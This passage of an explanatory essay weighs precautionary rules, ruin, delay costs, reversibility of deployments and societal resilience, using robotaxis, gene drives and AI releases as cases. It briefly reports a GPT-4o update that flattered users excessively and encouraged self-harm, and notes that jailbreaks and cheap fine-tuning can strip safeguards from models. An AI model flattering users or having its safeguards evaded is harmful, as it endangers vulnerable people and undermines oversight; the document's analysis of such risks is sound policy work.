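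This is a rough form of cost-benefit analysis, and it works best when much more is at stake on one side than the other. It works less well for a technology that might either end poverty or cause a catastrophe, because both the best and the worst case are extreme. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule can settle such cases, but he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

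### Can precaution forbid itself?

The best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle also comes from Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) he argues that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In a typical case that Quiggin mentions, restricting nuclear power out of caution might lead to more coal-fired power stations, which have poorly understood dangers of their own.

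Steel considers several common replies and finds them inadequate. Requiring a minimum of evidence before the principle applies does not help when there is just as much evidence that the precaution is harmful. Another reply is that officials need to consider only the danger that prompted the discussion. But doctors who give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection would be wrong to ignore the growth of resistant bacteria. A third reply is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But regulating is an act of government, so any harm a regulation causes falls under the stronger duty.

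In his own solution, Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Filling in the blanks produces a version of the principle, which must pass two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test. Steel uses the two tests to define proportionality, the idea that the response should match the plausibility and severity of the threat.

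The version of the precautionary principle that reads "ban anything that might possibly cause irreversible harm" fails the consistency test if banning nuclear power might lead to irreversible warming from coal, because it then forbids the ban as well. A more modest version, "where there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, use a feasible alternative", could justify replacing nuclear plants with wind farms, provided that there is no similar evidence against the wind farms. Steel adds that the principle cannot justify an action that no version can consistently recommend, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

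These tests answer the charge of incoherence, but they leave officials free to try one version after another until they find one that permits what they already wanted to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more practical reply to Sunstein, arguing that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. It relies on the European Environment Agency's early case studies, which were mostly of false negatives and so cannot show how often regulation does the greater harm.

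### Repeated chances of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong version of the principle but apply it only to a narrow class of dangers. They borrow the concept of ruin from gambling and insurance. A species that dies out cannot recover, just as a gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing.

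The reasoning that makes a small chance of ruin look reasonable once would also justify taking it again. If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite gain can offset.

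A precautionary rule restricted to global harm would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an accident would be terrible but local. It would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread, breed with wild plants and enter most of the food supply. As in Kolt and colleagues' argument about AI, regulators need to know only whether damage could spread through the whole system, so they can apply the rule under ignorance, when nobody can list the worst cases that maximin requires.

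The argument from repetition assumes that the risk does not shrink. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would never reach two in 10,000. The argument is strong against a practice that people will repeat indefinitely at the same risk, but much weaker against a single step or a technology that is becoming safer. Sunstein thinks the example of crops has also become less convincing with time. Even if a crop can spread everywhere, it may not be able to cause ruin.

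Infinite costs cause a further problem, because even a tiny, imagined chance of one outweighs any finite cost. Someone could imagine that banning modified crops leads to famine, then nuclear war, and finally extinction. If any chance of extinction counts as infinitely bad, the ban is infinitely bad as well, and comparing it with allowing the crops gives no answer. The philosopher Neil Manson raised this difficulty in 2002.

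Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are effectively zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This argument rules out many far-fetched natural disasters, but it doesn't cover a new technology or a new kind of ban, which has no such record. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on a simpler reply, which is that only realistic possibilities justify precaution. That is sensible, but deciding what is realistic requires at least a rough judgement of probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

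One could instead treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely so. If ruin were a million times as bad as the technology is good, people should reject the technology when the chance of ruin is above about one in a million. Far-fetched stories of ruin would then no longer be enough to rule out a technology, but one could also no longer claim that no gain is ever large enough to justify risking ruin.

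### Delay also kills

A technology that could end in disaster might also cure diseases or feed people. Sunstein makes this point about genetically modified food, where eliminating the worst case could also eliminate cheap nutrition for people in extreme poverty. If AI could prevent one in ten of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and all count equally, the delay is justified when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction would justify it.

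In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop, given that AI might greatly increase economic growth but also cause human extinction. According to a summary by Markus' Academy (2023), the first of his two models sets out this trade-off for a planner with logarithmic utility, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being.

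A similar calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year for as long as people use it, with a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that they can stop at any time and keep their gains. At the start, they value a year of life at six times their annual income. They should continue as long as 10% more income is worth more to them than avoiding a 1% chance of death, that is, until they value a year of life at ten times their annual income. How soon they reach that point depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion used earlier, which also describes how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

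| γ | Years of use | Final income compared with the start | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. With γ at 2, they should stop after less than five years, because by then they have a lot to lose and little use for more money. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not start at all in any of the three cases. Better estimates of the danger would therefore not by themselves settle the disagreement between people who value wealth differently.

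The table leaves out any lives that AI would save. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does, so people with a high γ could reasonably accept more risk for medical progress than for economic growth. This is the best argument against a long delay, but it holds only if AI would speed up that progress.

### More than one catastrophe

Precautions against a single danger may look affordable if other dangers are ignored. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for dangers that are less than catastrophic but 90% likely.

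The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that the problem remains even when all the probabilities are known. It can be a mistake to avert all of several catastrophes even if averting any one of them alone would be worthwhile. In their model, the benefits, measured in well-being, add up, while the costs multiply because each sacrifice makes people poorer and the next one then reduces their well-being more.

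Suppose there are five possible catastrophes. People would permanently give up as much as 20% of their consumption to avert any one of them, but doing so costs only 15%. With γ at 2, averting *n* of them multiplies the benefit side by 1 + 0.25*n* and the cost side by 1.176^*n*. The ratio of benefit to cost is 1.06 for one catastrophe, 1.08 for two and 1.07 for three. For all five it is just below 1, so people would be slightly worse off than if they had done nothing. They should avert only two, although a regulator who looked at each danger separately would have approved all five programmes.

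This is a reason to compare precautions before paying for any of them. It is much weaker when precautions are cheap or when one measure guards against several dangers.

### Choosing a rule for AI by its worst regret

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to the regulation of an AI company. The company divides its computing power among research to make its models more capable, research to make them safer, and services for customers. The regulator must set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works.

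Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. One is a baseline, nine change a single feature of it, and three combine several changes. For example, safety research may be more or less productive, or its results may partly stop working on stronger AI models. It may also make AI models more capable, or the danger may continue after AI reaches its final level in Gan's model. For each technology, Gan calculates the probability of catastrophe under thousands of possible divisions of computing power. Regret is how many percentage points higher that probability is than the lowest a regulator could achieve if they knew the technology. The chosen division must also keep customers' lost services within a limit and delay no advance by more than 12 months, whichever technology turns out to be real.

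In the main case, customers can use the computing power that research no longer needs at the end. The best division is then 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers, compared with 50%, 5% and 45% without regulation. The largest regret under this division is 5.9 points. In the ten technologies where safety research does not also make models more capable, the regret is zero, so the regulator loses nothing by committing early.

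All of the regret comes from the other three. If safety research also speeds up progress, customers get better models sooner and lose less from the rule. A regulator who knew this would therefore require more safety research, but one who must stay within the limits in every case cannot. Finding out whether safety research speeds up progress would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether it is weak would not reduce it. Minimax regret can therefore help to decide what to study first, even without probabilities for the 13 technologies.

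People can still face a high chance of catastrophe under a rule with small regret. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in the baseline without regulation, and the chosen rule lowers it only to 58%. For the worst technology, where danger continues at full strength after the final level, the chance is still above 99%, but the regret is zero because no affordable rule does better. Gan notes that measuring regret in percentage points shrinks the differences between rules when catastrophe is almost certain. The method covers only the technologies on the list, so the regret could be much larger if safety research works in a way nobody thought to include.

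## What makes a deployment reversible

Much of the case for deploying first rests on being able to stop later. In the two-period example, deploying first was justified if withdrawal failed less than five times in six, but nobody can look up such a probability for a real technology. A regulator can get some idea of it by asking five questions:

- Can anyone recall or disable the copies already in use?
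- Can users do without the product?
- Does the harm end once the product is gone?
- Does somebody have both the authority to withdraw it and a reason to do so?
- Will rivals go on supplying the same thing?

A single obstacle can be enough to make a deployment irreversible. Governments were able to end CFC production, and industry found substitutes, but the gases already in the atmosphere will stay there for decades.

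Dependence is easy to underestimate because it builds up while the product is working well. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with a newer one. The company had no technical difficulty withdrawing the model, but so many users objected that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

The table compares four kinds of deployment. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. No laboratory is known to have made them.

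| | Robotaxi fleet | AI model on its developer's servers | AI model with published weights | Gene drive or mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Within hours | Within hours | Impossible | Impossible, and the copies multiply |
| **Doing without it** | Easy while other transport exists | Easy at first, harder once businesses rely on it | The same | People may never have chosen to use it |
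| **Harm after withdrawal** | Ends, apart from injuries already done | Mostly ends, but stolen data stays stolen | Continues | Continues and may spread |
| **Authority and incentive** | A state permit | The developer, and governments with untested powers | Nobody controls all the copies | Nobody could carry out a withdrawal |
| **Rivals** | Need permits of their own | Often catch up within a year | Can copy and improve the model | One release anywhere may be enough |

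### Correcting in time

A product that someone can recall may still do lasting harm first. People have to detect the harm, decide what to do and carry out the withdrawal. If these steps take times *D*, *A* and *W*, and the harm becomes permanent after a time *L*, the deployment is reversible only if

*D* + *A* + *W* < *L*.

An off switch makes *W* short but does nothing for *D* and *A*, which are often much longer.

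A slow correction does more harm when use is growing. If use doubles every three months and a correction takes 18 months, use grows 64-fold before the correction takes effect. If harm is proportional to use, the total over those 18 months is about 15 times what it would be at steady use. Shortening the correction to nine months would cut the total harm by a factor of nine, whereas making the product half as harmful would only halve it.

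Sometimes harm becomes permanent once use passes a certain level, for instance when most schools have given up the alternative. With the same growth, the 18-month correction has to start before use reaches about 1.6% of that level, when there may be little evidence of harm. If use doubled only once a year, the correction could start at about 35% of that level. This is another advantage of limiting how fast a company scales up.

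Regulators may not know beforehand whether they could reverse a deployment. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, showed that the best amount to commit in that case lies between the best amounts for a fully reversible change and for an irreversible one. The best amount falls as irreversibility becomes more likely.

When reversal is possible but costly, Mäler found no general rule for whether expected learning favours committing to less. The two-period example shows why. Suppose early deployers can withdraw a harmful technology before it does damage, at a cost of *c*. If they will learn nothing, they keep using it, and the expected cost of being committed is 3. If they will learn the truth, they have to pay *c* one time in ten, so the expected cost is 0.1*c*. The prospect of learning therefore makes early deployment more attractive if *c* is below 30 and less attractive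 if it is above 30. A regulator who makes withdrawal cheaper, perhaps by requiring a working off switch before launch, can turn expected learning from a reason to wait into a reason to deploy early.

### A robotaxi fleet

The deployment of driverless cars by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is easy to reverse. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

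Waymo could stop quickly because it operates every car itself. It could also stop only the part that looked dangerous while continuing its service on city streets.

Waymo found it harder to establish that it had fixed the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but cars later drove into work zones again. According to Technopolis News, the new restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

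Waymo's overall safety record looks good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Although Waymo was analysing its own cars, the sample is large enough to make a substantial advantage plausible. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three over that distance. An average over all driving is also little evidence of how safely the cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

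If the cars are as safe on freeways as the average suggests, the pause may have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars. An unnecessary pause does little harm if it is short, so it is reasonable to pause after a few incidents.

### An AI model on its developer's servers

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company was removing access for all users. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,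 and access returned the next day.

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if governments recalled models for such narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

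Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its point about other models is important, because withdrawing one model does little good if users can get the same help elsewhere. Still, an 18-day suspension is far less disruptive than a permanent ban, so a government can reasonably order a suspension on weaker evidence. That argument would be weaker if suspensions became frequent, because businesses could no longer rely on the models.

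The government's authority was less settled than the technology, because it used export controls, which are not designed for recalling consumer products. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law.

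Withdrawal can also take a useful tool away from defenders, such as the companies that were using Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Bove reported that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again about a week before the controls ended. Such selective access is possible only while the developer controls the model.

### Published weights

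When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it gives up that control and, in the terms used earlier, uses up an option. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional".

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the correction works only where users choose to install it.

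Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, removing its safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Modifying the largest models still requires expensive hardware and some expertise, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

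Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, since users cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. However, a model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper. Developers can also attack their own model before release to see what it can do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

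There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own computers, and defenders depend less on a few companies. Users of an open model are also safe from a sudden suspension like Fable's, because nobody can recall the model, even if it proves dangerous.

Supporters of open release often argue that regulators should look at *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This is sensible for a single decision, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, twenty releases multiply it by about 2.7, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor.

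### Organisms that reproduce

A gene drive can spread without anyone else choosing to use it. In an ideal case, the drive copies itself perfectly, does the insects no harm and enters a population that mixes freely. The share of ordinary copies of the gene in each generation is then the square of the previous generation's share. If it starts at 99%, it falls to 98%, 96% and 92% over the next three generations, and after nine it is below 1%. Mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year. Real drives would spread less smoothly, partly because insects can evolve resistance.

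Biologists could try to overwrite a harmful gene drive by releasing a second one. But they could not recall the second drive either, and it would not restore the original genes.

Small pilots can be a bad choice when the technology spreads by itself. In the two-period example, a pilot covering 10% of people was worth 8.8 because any lasting harm was limited to those people. If the technology spreads beyond them, a harmful pilot does the full damage of 120, which lowers the pilot's value to 1 + 9 − 12 = −2. That is worse than holding back, even if nobody can learn anything by holding back.

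Some genetic modifications are designed to die out. The company Oxitec releases mosquitoes whose female offspring die, so the engineered gene fades from the population when releases stop. Researchers are working on "daisy-chain" drives, which should stop spreading after some generations. Such designs matter because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and permanently refusing to use gene drives could lead to many deaths. Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives eventually, began in Burkina Faso in 2019 by releasing sterile males without a drive. The country's government stopped the project in 2025.

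The case for holding back is much stronger for mirror bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could check their growth. The scientists recommended that nobody create them unless convincing evidence of safety emerged. Researchers can do much of the learning without making a living organism, by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. Society would also give up little by holding back, because chemists can make mirror molecules for use as drugs without bacteria.

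### Releasing AI models in stages

In a staged release, a developer takes the reversible steps first and the irreversible one last. OpenAI began one in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version, then two larger ones, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two graduate students had built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a staged release would reveal a serious danger. It is better evidence that withholding a model can quickly stop being useful because others can build their own.

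In 2026 developers released models in stages mainly because of cybersecurity. In April Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company first gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

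The end of a stage can be hard for outsiders to assess. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to make such abilities generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company released Fable 5 a week later, believing that new guardrails made it safe enough. Government and private testers had spent weeks attacking those safeguards, so the decision had some evidence behind it, but the company itself decided how much evidence was enough.

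The Chinese company Z.ai used a much shorter stage for GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, the company says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks for safety work. Selected security partners tested the model in the meantime, and Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present this as an example of good practice.

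A two-week delay may be long enough for a round of tests, but it is of limited use for strengthening safeguards that users can later remove, and it is short for fixing flaws in software worldwide. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, even for partners with about two months of access.

Competition also limits how long a stage can usefully last. Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces figures from Z.ai in which the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 for Fable 5, though it was still worse at exploiting them. A developer that holds back a model for longer than its lead lasts gains little unless defenders have used the time well.

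Some developers no longer treat restricted access as a temporary stage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* described Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos. The developer can learn from wide use and still cut off access, so it may never need to take the irreversible step.

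A developer can also release only part of a model for users to run on their own machines and keep the rest on its servers. It can then end access by switching off the part it kept. Casper and colleagues caution that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down.

### Can restrictions be undone?

A precautionary strategy also depends on reversibility, because somebody has to lift the restriction when evidence of safety arrives. In the two-period example, holding back was worth 9, assuming that deployment follows as soon as researchers find the technology safe. If there is a probability *h* that the restriction stays anyway, holding back is worth 9(1 − *h*). This is less than the 7 from deploying at once if *h* is above 2/9, or about 22%.

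Temporary limits have had mixed fates.

| Limit | When it was due to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International halt to commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | Review by 1990 | Still in force |
| US moratorium on taxing internet access, 1998 | After three years | Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 |
| Swiss moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, 2005 | After five years | Parliament had extended it four times by 2021 |
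| US pause in funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, 2014 | After a policy review | Ended in 2017, but a new pause followed in 2025 |
| Italian block on ChatGPT, March 2023 | When OpenAI met privacy demands | Ended after about four weeks |
| California's freeway restriction on Waymo, May 2026 | After corrective steps | Rides resumed, then stopped again in November |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | When Anthropic dealt with the safety problem | Ended after 18 days |

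Three of the seven hardened. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so three in seven is not an estimate of *h*. But the pattern is suggestive, because the cases that ended soonest were those where one company knew what it had to do and badly wanted to do it. In Fable's case, a White House adviser said publicly that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so the model could return (InfoQ, 2026).

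The limits that became entrenched had gained supporters who had other reasons for keeping them. Many people oppose whaling even where the stocks could sustain it, and Swiss farmers value being able to sell their crops as free of genetic modification. A Swiss national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no evidence that genetically modified crops harm health or the environment, but parliament still renewed the moratorium. Measures that protect a new industry can become entrenched too, as happened with the American tax moratorium, which restrained the government rather than a technology.

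The usual remedies are review dates and sunset clauses. A review date obliges officials to reconsider a restriction, but the restriction stays in force if they cannot agree. Under a sunset clause, the restriction ends unless someone renews it. The whaling halt had only a review date, and changing the halt takes a three-quarters majority. A sunset clause would have shifted the advantage from the halt's supporters to its opponents, although the Swiss case shows that renewal can become routine.

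Restrictions can also have effects that outlast them. Suppose a safety rule costs every company $5 million a year, which is 0.5% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion but half the revenue of one with sales of $10 million. Large companies that have already paid for compliance may defend the rule because it keeps out competitors. Bove reported that after the controls on Fable ended, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to new models and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on industry standards for judging jailbreaks. These arrangements may make AI safer, but established companies will have a large say in standards that newcomers may have to meet.

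A sunset clause can also end a restriction before slow-acting harms have had time to appear. The expiry date should therefore depend on how long the research will take. If people can learn about the harms only by using the technology, the regulator needs to allow a pilot that can be contained, or there will be no new evidence by the time the restriction expires.

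## Preparing society for harms nobody foresaw

Pilots, off switches and sunset clauses apply to a technology or the rules about it. A society can also leave the technology alone and get better at absorbing damage and recovering from it. The IRGC framework combines this resilience with precaution. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that resilience is usually a better strategy than precaution.

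### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasts anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear and "learning to bounce back" (quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, 2007). A ban on certain drugs is an example of anticipation. An inventive medical industry is a source of resilience because it can develop treatments for diseases nobody has heard of yet.

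Preventing specific disasters works only if the predictions are right. Suppose one of 20 possible disasters will happen and do 100 units of damage. For the same money, a government could either prevent three of them or build general capacity that reduces the damage from any of them by 30%. If nobody knows which disaster is coming, prevention has a 15% chance of covering the right one, so it avoids 15 units of damage on average, while general capacity avoids 30. Prevention is better only if experts can pick three disasters with more than a 30% chance of including the right one, and when harms are little understood, the right one may not even be among the 20.

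Wildavsky thought societies learn to handle unforeseen harms through trial and error. According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his ideas, he contrasted this with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they know it is safe. People who make small mistakes find out what goes wrong and how to repair it. If they never make them, they will lack practice when something goes wrong anyway.

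He also argued that wealth protects people, because they can spend it on better food, safer homes and doctors. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes the minimum test he drew from this, that a safety rule must save more people than it kills. The test is reasonable, but deaths from income lost to regulation are hard to estimate, so supporters and opponents of a rule can usually both find estimates that support their position.

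Trial and error also requires people to survive their errors. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if a society were so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, it would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

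### Means of resilience

| Means | What it does against an unknown harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Diversity of methods** | If one method has a hidden flaw, people can still use the others | The alternatives may share the flaw |
| **Spare capacity** | Hospitals, power stations and staff can take on a sudden extra load, whatever caused it | It looks wasteful in normal years, so managers cut it |
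| **Containment** | Barriers limit the damage while people look for the cause | The harm may spread by a route without barriers |
| **Emergency response** | Trained teams can diagnose a new problem and act quickly | Nobody responds to a harm that nobody has noticed |
| **Flexible design** | Engineers can replace a faulty part without rebuilding everything | Engineers have to plan for it early |

Diversity makes a total failure less likely, but doesn't reduce the average number of people affected. Suppose there are four designs for a product, each with an independent 10% chance of a fatal hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same design, there is a 10% chance that it fails for everyone. If a quarter of people use each design, the chance of at least one failure rises to 34%, but the chance that all four fail falls to one in 10,000. On average, 10% of people are affected in both cases. Diversity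 is still worthwhile because a total failure is usually much more than four times as bad as one that affects a quarter of people, who can get help from those whose product still works.

Spare capacity is easier to lose than to build. If an emergency brings 15% more patients, a hospital with 80% of its beds full can take them, but one with 95% full would need 109% of its beds, even though it looks better run until the emergency comes.

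### How resilience changes the choice

In the two-period example, deploying now was better than holding back if the chance of harm was below one in 12, because the expected loss was then smaller than the first-period benefit of 10. If society could halve the loss by preparing for it, deploying now would be better for any chance of harm below one in six. At the original 10% chance, deploying now would then be worth 13, compared with 9 for holding back.

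Preparation also costs something. If it cost 5, deploying now would be worth only 8, and holding back would again be the better choice. Some of the cost shouldn't count against the technology, though, because spare hospital beds and trained emergency teams also help in other disasters.

Now suppose the possible loss is 12,000. If preparation halves it, the acceptable probability rises from one in 1,200 to one in 600, so a 10% chance of harm is still 60 times too high. Preparation may therefore save many lives without making it sensible to deploy first. If the harm is ruin, preparing to recover may not help, because there may be nobody left to do so.

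### Resilience instead of limits on AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues against "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that limits on AI would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. Governments could at least partly enforce the nuclear limits because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even customers'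 access to models on company servers. Society would still rely on a single barrier, which could fail if somebody found a cheaper method of training.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen what attackers target. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and automated their testing. Governments did not restrict access to computers. People who want to make biological weapons still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

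Strictly speaking, DNA screening provides robustness, because it guards against a threat that people have already identified. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, lists four kinds of policy under resilience. Of these, protecting democratic institutions and building technical and policy expertise are more likely to help with unforeseen harms than measures that assume AI will remain under human control.

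The case for resilience doesn't depend on the view that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls that view "deeply wrong" but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing defenders while adversaries speed up would be dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that restrictions could help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. A more awkward political problem for their strategy is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together, which they say the US government does badly. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but until that happens, a government can't safely drop its limits by relying on preparations it hasn't made.

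### Adapting to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues treat preparation as a complement to limits on AI. They expect limits alone to become less practical as AI gets cheaper to build. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

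"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five stages. Someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Limits on AI affect the first two stages, and adaptation affects the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which leaves the criminal fewer targets. It can train its staff and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that the emails are less likely to work. It can also plant misleading documents among the real ones, which makes whatever the criminal steals less useful.

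All three defences require somebody to have anticipated fraudulent emails. Protection against new dangers depends on how well a society can notice a risk, choose a response and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They acknowledge that the cycle can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood, and the harms of AI are often harder to trace to their cause.

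Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar mixture of measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Stronger infrastructure and institutions would help with harms nobody foresaw, while tools for detecting AI-generated content address a familiar problem.

### The PHP2Shell flaws

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. In some conditions, attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on a server without logging in. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

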